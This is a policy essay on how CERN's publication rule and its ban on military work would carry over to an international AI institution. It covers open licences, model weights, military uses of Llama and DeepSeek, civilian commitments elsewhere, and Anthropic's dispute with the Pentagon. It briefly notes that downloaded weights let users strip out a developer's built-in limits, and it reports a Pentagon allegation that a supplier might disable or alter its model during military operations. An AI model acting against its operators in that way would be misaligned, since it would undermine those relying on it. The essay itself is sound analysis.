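*Final Report from the Task Force on Open Source Software Licence* (Fluckiger, 2012) reversed the 2005 advice. It traced CERN's openness to the publication rule and recommended releasing software as open source whenever possible, with the GPL as the default. It allowed exceptions where agreements with partners or funders prevented it, or where another licence would spread the software more widely. CERN could also keep a program to itself if preparing it for release would take too much effort, or if the code was so poor that it might embarrass the laboratory.

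Later guidance gave staff somewhat more room to keep control of software. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) recommends a proprietary licence in some cases, such as when a commercial partner is interested in a specialised program, when the developers have clear reasons to control the source code, or when bad adaptations by non-experts could harm CERN. Neither these software policies nor the data policy lists danger to the public as a ground for withholding. The closest ground is the concern about non-experts, which refers to harm to CERN.

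CERN treats the designs of its electronics and other equipment in much the same way. In 2011 it adopted an Open Hardware Licence, which lets anyone see, study, modify and share a design, according to the Open Hardware Repository's *CERN Open Hardware Licence*. In 2020 CERN released a second version in three variants, with broader coverage, including chip designs.

The CERN Council brought these efforts together in an Open Science Policy, which took effect on 1 October 2022. CERN (2022) said it aimed to make all the laboratory's research "fully accessible". But the older exceptions still apply, so raw data remain closed and the five-year target for reconstructed data is unchanged.

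### Patents, suppliers and passwords

A patent restricts who may use an invention, but the patent office publishes the description, so patenting a result is compatible with making it public. The conflict is mostly about timing. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing usually loses the right to a patent, so CERN engineers who want one must wait to publish until they have filed. CERN's Knowledge Transfer Group obtains legal protection for some technologies, but under the policy that Fluckiger quotes, spreading a technology takes priority over earning money from it when the two conflict.

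Article II requires CERN to publish the results of its own experimental and theoretical work. It does not mention suppliers' secrets or computer security, but it can be read as allowing CERN to keep both secret without an exception. A magnet manufacturer's confidential drawings are someone else's work, and a firewall configuration or a list of passwords is not a scientific result. An AI institution could make the same argument about a chipmaker's designs and its own security arrangements, but the argument would be much weaker for a model it had trained itself.

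### Licences that exclude armies

When CERN publishes a result, it gives up most of its control over how the result is used, because readers don't sign the promises that CERN's partners do. It could try to keep that control by writing a non-military condition into the licence for whatever it publishes, as it has tried with some software.

Standard open-source licences can't forbid military use. The Open Source Initiative approves only licences that let any person or group use the software in any field of endeavour. The 2012 task force told CERN to use widely adopted licences that the Initiative had approved, which let armies use the software too. CERN later acknowledged in a note to its 2017 policy that its clause on non-military use "cannot be enforced" under an open-source licence. CERN also can't revoke an open-source licence after distributing the software.

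This does not break the non-military rule, but it means CERN has to choose, for each program, between open release and a say in who uses the result.

CERN considered both options for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at the laboratory. *World-Wide Web distribution conditions* (Berners-Lee, 1993), an unratified draft from January 1993, set prices for some of the software and excluded military users from every category of paid use. It also offered the basic client, the basic server and a shared library of code under GPL-type licences, which armies were free to accept, so the exclusion would not have kept them off the Web. On 30 April CERN put these three components in the public domain and gave permission to "anyone to use, duplicate, modify and distribute" them, according to CERN's *Licensing the Web*. CERN Courier describes this as a deliberate decision to release the code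 without conditions. Fluckiger calls it "nearly fatal", because CERN gave up its intellectual property.

CERN also opened up its Program Library, which was once restricted. Under older terms, CERN gave advance permission to scientific institutes that took part in its experiments or had a collaboration agreement with it. This limited who could use the library without asking, not what they could use it for. CERN later removed the limit by relicensing the library under the GPL.

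A few routines could not be released openly because they came from FLUKA, a program that simulates how particles travel through matter. Alfredo Ferrari, who co-wrote FLUKA, protested when volunteers prepared the library for a Linux distribution. In *Review Request* (2005), he pointed out that the package contained parts of FLUKA that nobody had authorised for free redistribution. They had apparently been included by accident.

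FLUKA has kept its non-military condition. Physicists use the program for work such as planning radiation shielding, and weapons laboratories also need to know what radiation does to materials. An earlier joint licence from CERN and INFN, Italy's nuclear physics institute, is still on the FLUKA website. It allowed only internal, non-commercial, non-military scientific use. Users could not pass the program on or alter its core, and they needed written permission to publish certain comparisons between FLUKA's internal physics models and other codes, even though CERN has a duty to publish. CERN's *Introduction to FLUKA* (2024) confirms that CERN still grants licences for non-military use only and that every user must register.

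The terms for Flair, a graphical interface for FLUKA, are even stricter in some ways. CERN's *Flair Single User Licence Agreement* says that each licence expires two years after the software's release and that the user must then destroy all copies. CERN's *Bilateral Collaboration Agreements Licensing* lists "no military use" among the usual conditions when CERN shares software with a single organisation. In all these cases CERN knows who has the software and forbids them to pass it on, which makes the ban on military use at least somewhat meaningful but prevents the software from being generally available.

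Anyone can download Colt, a library of mathematical routines for the Java programming language, but part of it carries a non-military condition. CERN's *Colt License Agreement* allows CERN's own packages to be used for any purpose. Several physics programmers wrote a second group of packages, called hep.aida, and expressly forbade any use of them related to military applications.

Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, classed the restricted code as non-free and removed it. In *COLT for Debian*, Tille (2015) reports that several attempts to reach the original authors and have the restriction lifted had failed. The developers of IGV, a program for viewing genomes, had already rewritten their software to avoid the same packages, according to an exchange quoted in *IGV license* (Jackman, 2010). The restriction therefore led civilian volunteers and the developers of a genomics tool to stop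 using the code. There is no sign that it ever stopped an army, although there would be no evidence if an army had quietly complied.

The case for such clauses is stronger than Colt's history suggests. Civil Software Licenses, a proposal for civilian-only terms, concedes that armies may be immune from lawsuits but points out that they usually buy their weapons from companies, which may not be. A manufacturer that built the code into a missile would breach the licence, and the code's owner could sue. This could deter a large company with cautious lawyers. But the owner would first have to find its code inside a secret weapon. To adopt such a clause, CERN would also have to give up the standard licences that make its software easy for everyone else to use.

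### What the publication rule would cover in AI

If the founders of a CERN for AI copied the publication rule word for word, they would have to decide which of the institution's outputs counted as "results". Papers clearly would, and an institution that published only papers could argue that it was doing what CERN did for much of its history. But few AI researchers today would be satisfied with that, because a paper that reports a model's performance is hard to check without the model.

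Test results are the closest thing in AI to physics measurements. A test of how often a model writes working software, or whether it can help a novice make a poison, produces an experimental result, so the rule would require the institution to publish both. Under CERN's practice, the institution could finish its analysis first, but it could not withhold a result because it was alarming.

Article II doesn't mention software, which includes training code. But CERN's task force derived its preference for open source from the publication rule, so an AI institution that followed CERN would release its training code by default, with exceptions for cases such as a contract with a partner.

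The comparison with CERN works less well for datasets. Collision data raise no copyright or privacy problems, but a frontier model's training data consist largely of text and images that other people made, and the institution may have no right to republish them. It could treat the selection and cleaning of the data as its own result and publish its methods for those. It could not easily use CERN's reason for keeping raw data closed, because text is easy to read and thousands of AI developers would know what to do with it.

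### Are weights a result or an instrument?

The argument for treating a model's weights as an instrument starts with Article II of the Convention, which covers the construction and operation of accelerators in one paragraph and the publication of results in another. CERN builds the LHC and publishes what physicists learn from it, and keeping the machine is not considered a breach of the publication rule. Researchers could likewise run experiments on a large AI model and publish their findings without releasing the weights.

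An institution that took this view could still share its model widely through structured access, which lets people use or study a model through a controlled service without getting its weights. CERN shares its accelerators in a similar way, by letting outside teams use them on site for experiments it has approved. A service open to all qualified researchers might count as making the model "otherwise generally available".

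On the other side, a training run is itself an experiment. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until the run ends, and the weights are its output. The accelerator comparison also leaves out a difference in cost. CERN has never had to decide whether to give everyone a collider, because each one costs billions, while copying weights costs next to nothing. If CERN could copy the LHC that cheaply, its member states would certainly want to know why it didn't.

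Calling a model's weights an instrument would not justify keeping everything else about the model secret, either. CERN publishes many of its hardware designs under open licences. The equivalent for an AI model would be its architecture, training code and a full description of the training process. A government or company with enough data and computing power could use these to train a similar model.

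Neither label fits every model, and a model's purpose is probably a better guide. If researchers train a small model to test an idea about training, the weights are part of the evidence, and the rule should cover them. A frontier model that an institution builds as a shared facility for hundreds of research groups is much more like an accelerator. But the same weights can be both evidence and a facility, and Article II has no test for deciding how to treat them. Founders who wanted to keep some weights closed would be wise to write that exception into their treaty.

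Withholding weights would also need its own justification, because CERN's reasons don't apply to them. CERN concentrates its public releases on levels 2 and 3 because outsiders could do little with the raw data, whereas weights are sensitive because outsiders could do a great deal with them. Someone who downloads collision data can reanalyse old events but cannot order a new collision at a higher energy. Someone who downloads weights has the working model and can remove many of the limits that its developer built in. A lack of tacit knowledge is also less of a barrier than in particle physics, since a capable model can help explain how to run it.

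An AI institution could adopt CERN's delays more easily than its reasons for closing raw data, but the delays would have a different effect. A collision recorded in 2015 is just as good evidence about nature today, so physicists who wait eight years for it lose little but time. AI models become outdated much faster. If an institution released its weights after five years, others would probably have built much stronger models by then, so the release would help attackers less than an immediate one. It would also come too late for most researchers who wanted to study a frontier model.

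## What would "no military work" mean for a general-purpose AI model?

Armies would want to use almost any frontier model, whether an institution published the weights at once, published them years later or only offered access to the model as a service. Whether military use broke a non-military rule would depend on what the rule prohibited. A purpose rule prohibits the institution from doing work for military ends. A partner rule excludes military members, staff and funders. An end-use rule prohibits military use of the results by anyone.

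### Where CERN's commitments come from

Article II prohibits work done for a military purpose, though this is clearer in the French text than in the English. Because the rule depends on purpose, the antimatter experiments of the 1980s were hard to judge. The article does not exclude military partners, and it could hardly have done so when nearly every founding state had an army.

CERN added a partner rule in practice by turning away groups that worked on missiles and military lasers. It added an end-use rule by contract. The *Co-operation Agreement* (2015) between CERN, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation limits all three to non-military uses of their joint results. A strict partner rule would have excluded the Department of Energy, which also looks after the American nuclear arsenal, but the end-use rule let CERN work with it. The agreement gives CERN little means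 of enforcement, however, because the parties must settle disputes by consultation and, except for some over intellectual property, may not take them to any outside forum.

CERN puts similar terms into its contracts with companies. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* describes the ban on military applications as "anchored in the CERN Convention", though Article II sets no limit on customers. CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) also rules out knowledge transfer for military applications. But it defines knowledge transfer as something CERN does deliberately and under a written agreement, so the ban doesn't cover people who just read CERN's papers.

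For an AI institution, the choice of rule would matter more than it does at CERN. The table applies each rule to four cases.

| Case | Purpose rule | Partner rule | End-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry asks for a tool to find software flaws | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless the ministry forgoes military use |
| An army adapts a published model | No breach by the institution | No breach | Breach by the army, with little remedy |
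| A safety team needs classified knowledge to test for weapons-related capability | Allow, if the aim is prevention | Refuse, or keep the testers separate | Allow, if the ministry makes no military use of the findings |
| A published training method makes everyone's models cheaper | Allow | Allow | No way to bind readers |

### A tool to find software flaws

If a member state's defence ministry asked the institution to adapt its model to search software for security flaws, a purpose rule would require the institution to refuse. This would be true even if the ministry only wanted to protect its own networks, because protecting an army's networks is a military requirement. An end-use rule would also prevent the work, because the ministry could not promise non-military use and still use the model as it intended.

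The case is harder when a civilian agency requests the same tool to protect hospitals and power stations. A purpose rule lets the institution build it, and the ministry can then get a copy from the agency. That would be easier in countries where the agency has close ties to the intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises hospitals and businesses, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. An end-use rule works better here because the institution can make the agency promise not to pass the tool on, and would know who was responsible if the promise were broken.

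Separating defence from attack doesn't help much. Altmann and colleagues report that Flanders, which had long kept public money out of military research at civil institutions, began in 2018 to allow it for work that did not support offensive weapons. That distinction works for helmets and shells, but not for a program that finds software flaws, which people can use either to repair the flaws or to break in.

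Armies already want general-purpose models for this job. McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, have read thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related procurement documents. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province that asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers. The range would integrate DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A US congressional report of November 2026 cited a notice with the same two phrases. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees behind the report did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. These documents describe what the army wanted to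 buy, so they don't show how well it worked.

### An army adapts a published model

Meta's Llama models are the best-known test of an end-use rule on open weights. Meta's terms in 2024 forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, from Llama 2 (Pomfret and Pang 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of their three institutions came under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

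The researchers built ChatBIT by taking a version of Llama with 13 billion weights and training it further to answer questions about military matters. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence, and they planned to explore strategic planning and command decisions later. They did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether anyone had put it into service. They had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". She doubted that they had achieved much. She had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but she was probably right about ChatBIT. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

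Meta could do little except call the army's use unauthorised. Three days after the Reuters report, on 4 November (Fortune, 2024), Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Another contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The timing suggests that the Reuters story sped up Meta's decision, but Clegg did not mention it. After this, Meta's ban in effect allowed some armies to use Llama and not others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT and Scale AI's Defense Llama among the world's military command systems,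 both at the demonstration stage.

An institution with a purpose rule would not have broken it in the ChatBIT affair, because the institution itself would have done nothing for any army. It would have broken the rule if it had done what Meta did next. An end-use rule would have given it grounds to object to what the Chinese researchers did, but no practical way to stop them.

China's army has since moved to Chinese models. Over six months of 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents that called for tools built on DeepSeek. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. In January 2026, according to IANS, the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

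Keeping the weights private would not fully secure an end-use rule either. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, but AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used those companies' models to help train military ones. The technique, distillation, needs only the text a model produces. A developer collects many of the model's answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Structured access still helps, because the provider can close accounts and watch for people who harvest answers in bulk. The provider can also require customers to sign an end-use rule, though a powerful customer may refuse, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

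### Classified knowledge and military partners

Secrecy hinders a safety team that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people best able to judge the model's answers work in weapons laboratories and the law forbids them to discuss much of what they know. A purpose rule permits the team to work with them, provided the team's aim really is to stop the model from giving such help.

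A strict partner rule would shut out the most competent testers and make the institution less safe. Following the example of CERN's fences, the institution could avoid this by letting a government team test the model from the team's own building, through a controlled service. The team would report only whether the model had passed, so the institution would have to trust a result that it could neither check nor explain. If its treaty copied Article III of CERN's Convention, which lets member states withhold information on security grounds, the institution could not insist on more detail.

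An end-use rule has a different weakness in this case. If a model produces a good solution to a weapons problem, the testers learn something of military value, and they will still know it when they return to their usual work. The institution could ask them to report such answers only to the safety team, but it couldn't know whether they complied.

The testing might also have to cover more than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have concentrated on these hypothetical dangers and neglected armies' existing uses of AI in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. If they are right, a safety team would also need advice from people whose job is to choose military targets, which a partner rule would make even more awkward.

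Outside the safety team, a partner rule is hard to apply because military connections are so common. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and institutes with old military ties won the most, but the winners also included what the paper calls "nontraditional vendors". Some contact with the military doesn't show up in contracts. The congressional report that IANS covered describes several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, by people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits meant there was a channel between the unit and Zhipu.

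Western suppliers would cause the same difficulty. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the companies that rent it out include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of them on Clegg's list of partners for bringing Llama to government agencies. An AI institution that refused to deal with any company that served an army might be unable to train a frontier model. The institution could reasonably limit the partner rule to members, staff and funders, and treat suppliers as CERN treats a firm that sells it office software.

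### A cheaper way to train models

In the last case, researchers with no military aim or partner find a way to train a model with a fraction of the usual computing power, and they publish it, as the publication rule would require. An end-use rule is useless here because the result is an idea. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so there is no licence in which to put a condition. A patent could exclude military use, but it would do little to stop a secret programme abroad.

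This could nevertheless help armies more than anything else the institution published. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese military researchers credit DeepSeek with reducing the need for computing power, so that advanced reasoning can run on Chinese chips weaker than the best available. One of their papers reports that training DeepSeek takes about 40 per cent less energy than training models in the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Another reports that DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and argues that it could therefore run on drones. These figures come from institutions that were promoting the model, and other Chinese specialists were more sceptical, but it is plausible that DeepSeek's design reduces the resources needed.

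Published research that makes AI more efficient helps some armies more than others. An army that can buy any chips it wants saves some money, while one that export controls have cut off from the best chips may gain a capability it could not otherwise have had. To prevent this, an end-use rule would probably have to forbid nearly all research into making AI more efficient, including work that lets a university with a small budget study large models. A purpose rule is clear and lets the institution publish, but it ignores the most important military consequence.

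### The argument that no frontier laboratory is civilian

If general-purpose models are this useful to armies, one could conclude that an AI institution can't keep even a purpose rule. The argument goes like this:

1. A general capability, such as reading, planning or writing software, is also a military capability.
2. Whoever builds the first builds the second.
3. So no laboratory that builds frontier models is civilian.

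What armies ask for is good evidence for the first premise. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a Chinese military unit requested a system based on DeepSeek for translation, extracting information, answering questions, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Most of that is office work. So was one use of Llama that Clegg described, in which Oracle condensed aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could make repairs faster. An army is partly a large bureaucracy with a lot of equipment to maintain, so a model that helps an airline will help an air force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military applications of AI "unusually small".

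The gap widens as the work gets closer to killing people. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender were not general-purpose models. They argue that models built for one narrow military task do it better, and that commercial laboratories were therefore working with armed forces to retrain general models on military data. Chinese specialists had similar doubts in 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they thought that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the smaller V3 reasoned less well and was sometimes too aggressive in assigning targets. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these faults are a poor reason for confidence now. Khlaaf and colleagues also note that commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, which may give them some capacity for surveillance even without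 military retraining.

The first premise is therefore about right for staff work and hacking, and only partly right for weapons.

The second premise depends on what "builds" means. A laboratory that makes a good general model does cause a military capability to exist. But Article II, at least in French, concerns the purpose of an activity, and people can foresee an effect without aiming at it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to cause pain. A fair test for an AI institution would be whether it would consider a project a failure if no army ever used the result. A model for designing medicines would pass, and the defence ministry's tool would not.

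This reply preserves the purpose rule but leaves two problems. First, an institution can easily state a civilian purpose that doesn't match its real one. If the member states voted for the budget because they expected a military advantage, the institution's work would have a partly military purpose even if every researcher was thinking about medicine. Second, people are responsible for harm they could foresee, so an institution that expects armies to be using its model within weeks has to weigh that before releasing it, whatever its purpose.

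Another reply is that the argument would make CERN a military laboratory. CERN gave the World Wide Web to everyone without conditions in 1993, and armies use it daily. If foreseeable military use were enough, CERN would have lost its civilian status by then, which few people would accept. This is a good objection to the argument as it stands, but the two institutions still differ. The Web was a by-product of CERN, whose main output, facts about particles, is of very little use to an army. An AI institution's main output would be the model itself, which is what the army wants.

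The most practical reply is that a general model needs further work before it becomes a weapon. Somebody has to gather targeting data, retrain the model on it, connect it to sensors and launchers, test the system and teach soldiers to use it. Organisations other than the model's developer often do this work. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama for military missions, and private companies other than DeepSeek won most of the Chinese contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. Civil Software Licenses, which proposes civilian-only licence terms, likewise argues that the danger of most dual-use software lies in how others may modify or reuse it.

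An AI institution could refuse all of these steps, and outsiders could usually tell whether it had. Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw a similar boundary for stricter oversight, which they would apply to systems that can't work without AI, carry risks specific to AI, and use AI to help decide or advise on the use of lethal force. Defense Llama would probably meet these criteria, but Llama by itself would not.

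However, the steps are getting easier, because frontier models now write most kinds of software and so can do part of the work of connecting themselves to other systems. Finding software flaws hardly needs the later steps, because a working method of breaking into a computer is already close to a weapon. This reply is therefore strong for missiles and drones but weak for cyber operations.

### Grading research by its closeness to defence

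CERN and an AI institution differ greatly in how easily an army could use their work, though this doesn't mean that no frontier laboratory is civilian. An army that wanted to exploit a CERN measurement would usually need years of engineering, if it found a use for it at all. Six researchers adapted Llama for military use with a modest set of dialogues. The purpose rule kept military orders out of CERN, and outsiders could take little of military value from its work. The same rule would keep military orders out of an AI institution, but most of the military value would still be available to outsiders.

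Since the difference is one of degree, one alternative to the yes-or-no rule is a scale. *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), by CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, proposes one. It argues that all advanced technologies in strategic fields have some relevance to defence, so the useful question is one "of degree, not kind". In the first of its three illustrative levels, civil research at 5 per cent "defence-proximity" would stay open to people, information and materials from anywhere. At 50 per cent the institution would add selective restrictions, and at 95 per cent it would apply full security.

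CESAER wants the European Union to divide its money in the same way. The Union's next research programme, FP10, would fund work at the lowest levels, and the European Defence Fund would take over as the work moved closer to military use. The percentages are only examples, and CESAER expects experts to decide case by case, based on the nature of the research, its context and the partners involved.

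This would handle the classified tests better than a partner rule does, since the institution could put them at a middle level and admit the testers under restrictions. The ministry's tool would go near the top of the scale, and the cheaper training method would presumably go near the bottom, despite its value to armies. A frontier model has no obvious place, because the same weights would belong at the bottom if a hospital used them and at the top if a targeting unit did. An expert panel could only guess at the mix of uses, since the institution must decide about release before it knows who the users will be.

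A scale is also easier to loosen than a prohibition. Member states that wanted more military work could appoint more accommodating experts, or move a project from 5 to 50 per cent, without amending any treaty. Under CERN's Convention, by contrast, one government can block a change to Article II. CESAER itself keeps yes-or-no tests for legal compliance, such as export control. An AI institution could likewise keep an absolute ban on work for military ends and use grades for decisions that the ban leaves open, such as how closely to guard a project and whom to admit to it.

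## Have civilian-only commitments survived when governments wanted the technology?

CERN's ban on military work has lasted since 1953, but armies have never wanted much from CERN, so its survival is weak evidence that a similar ban would last at an AI institution, whose main product every defence ministry would want. Other organisations have made similar promises under more pressure, in treaties, funding laws, university charters and companies' terms of use. The form of the promise affected whether it lasted, though less than one might expect.

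### The European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) is the closest parallel to CERN. It replaced the two space organisations Europe set up after Amaldi's campaign, and its 1975 Convention commits it to cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". As at CERN, every member state must accept any amendment.

Armies have wanted satellites from the start, because a camera used to monitor the wheat harvest can also be used to count tanks. ESA helped to build Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, which has an encrypted service that armed forces may use. ESA's commitment to peaceful purposes allowed this because many governments take "peaceful" in space law to mean "non-aggressive", though in everyday speech it is closer to "civilian". Under the legal reading, a spy satellite is peaceful as long as its owner isn't attacking anyone.

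At a meeting in Bremen in November 2025, ESA's members agreed a record budget of about €22 billion and backed a programme called European Resilience from Space. The programme aims to provide satellite images, navigation and secure communications to governments, including their defence ministries. The members treated this as compatible with ESA's Convention and did not amend it.

They had a decent argument, since a satellite that warns of an invasion threatens nobody and the Convention never used the word "civilian". But the non-aggressive reading excludes very little in practice. A photograph of a bridge can help an army guard it or destroy it, and nearly every army believes it is the defender. CERN's wording would be harder to stretch this way, because even a purely defensive army has military requirements.

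### Research money for civilian use only

The regulation that created Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The requirement applies to a project's purpose and doesn't restrict who takes part. According to Altmann and colleagues, Spanish universities have joined EU-funded projects with Israeli defence firms. They cite press investigations which found that money from Horizon Europe and the separate European Defence Fund had in some cases benefited companies whose technology was reportedly in use in Gaza. They don't separate the two funds, so it is unclear how much of this happened under Horizon Europe.

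The European Commission began to question the limit in its white paper of January 2024. By March 2025 it had stated in its rearmament plan that the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs young companies, would invest in dual-use technologies. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034 that would open research funding to dual-use work. In the debate that followed, CESAER put forward its scheme for grading projects by how close they are to defence.

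The civil limit expires with the programme every seven years, and it ends without a repeal unless its supporters persuade lawmakers to include it in the next regulation. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can adopt that regulation, so a single pacifist government can't block one that omits the limit.

In 2018 a minister, Philippe Muyters, issued new guidelines that loosened Flanders' restrictions on public money for military research, which dated from the 1990s. The Flemish authorities have since relaxed the rules further, and several universities are still arguing about what limits to keep. In French-speaking Wallonia, which has large arms manufacturers, the authorities actively support military research, and Belgium's defence ministry has announced €1.8 billion for research and development. Flemish universities that kept to the old policy would have missed out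 on much of that money.

### Civil clauses at universities and laboratories

A civil clause is a commitment by a university or laboratory to do research for civilian purposes only. More than 70 German universities and research institutions have one. The first clauses came from outside pressure. When the Technical University of Berlin opened in 1946, the occupying powers banned it from military research because its predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket. Ten years later the Allies pressed the West German government to keep a new nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe peaceful. The Berlin university voluntarily reaffirmed its clause in 1991, and many other institutions adopted theirs after long debates among staff and students.

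A state parliament can overrule a university's civil clause. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the army and bans civil clauses. The same year, the Academy of Media Arts in Cologne, which is in a different state, adopted a new one. A committee of Germany's main science bodies has also raised the possibility that some clauses infringe the constitutional right to freedom of research, since a researcher may want to work on defence. The Bavarian law is an odd remedy for that, because it protects researchers' freedom by removing the university's freedom to adopt a clause.

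DESY, the Hamburg laboratory that Ellis urged to stay civilian, came under pressure from its own management. Its guiding principles require research with peaceful goals. In June 2024 the directorate asked staff whether that limit was still appropriate or whether DESY should allow military research, and opponents soon started a petition. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, feared that military work would restrict access to the site and drive away foreign partners. He also pointed out that DESY is in the middle of Hamburg, so an attack on it could be catastrophic for people living nearby. In 2025 Ellis still hoped that DESY would resist, so the question was still open.

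In Japan the commitment came from scientists themselves. Their representative body, the Science Council of Japan, vowed in 1950 never to take part in research for war, and said much the same in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time, choosing projects likely to lead to military equipment. The Council saw that this funding tested open publication as well as the rule against military work. After two years of debate, it reaffirmed both earlier statements in 2017. The new statement also objected to government intervention in the research and asked for more money for civilian fields that would assure "unrestricted publication of research results".

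The Council kept its principle but had no power to close the ministry's fund. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who describes these events in the collection by Altmann and colleagues, thinks the spirit of the pledges has survived, although the government now encourages scientists to do research that could have military uses.

Some universities now restrict research by partner rather than by purpose. Since December 2024, the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has reviewed all its international collaborations. It reportedly stops those that have dual-use potential and involve partners in listed countries, currently Iran, Israel and Russia. CERN's Council dealt with Russia in a similar way. This approach may be easier to defend in public than a ban on all military work, but it doesn't ensure that a university's research stays civilian.

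### OpenAI and Google

AI companies gave up their restrictions faster than any of these institutions. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people.

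No law required either change, and no one outside the companies had a vote on it. They had made their promises to reassure employees and the public, and could withdraw them by editing a web page. By the time they did so, government contracts were attractive and rivals were taking them.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, never promised to stay civilian. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not enforce these two limits technologically and had no direct view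 of how the Pentagon used its model, so they existed only as written terms.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of the company's own restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

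On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both limits. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

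Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, describes Anthropic as the first American company to receive the designation.

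In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's formal case, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If he remembered this correctly, it is the Pentagon's best point, because no commander wants to have to call a supplier during an attack. But the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his warning about sabotage.

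Supporters of the Pentagon also had an argument that didn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because that leaves the armed forces uncertain about what they can rely on. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compared Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the Pentagon a fighter with a list of targets it may not bomb. The comparison works well for the question of who should decide how the military uses a technology, but less well for reliability, because manufacturers do tell air forces what their aircraft can't safely do, and one of Amodei's two limits rested mainly on a claim of that kind.

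### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had used two procurement laws whose challenges are heard in different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained.

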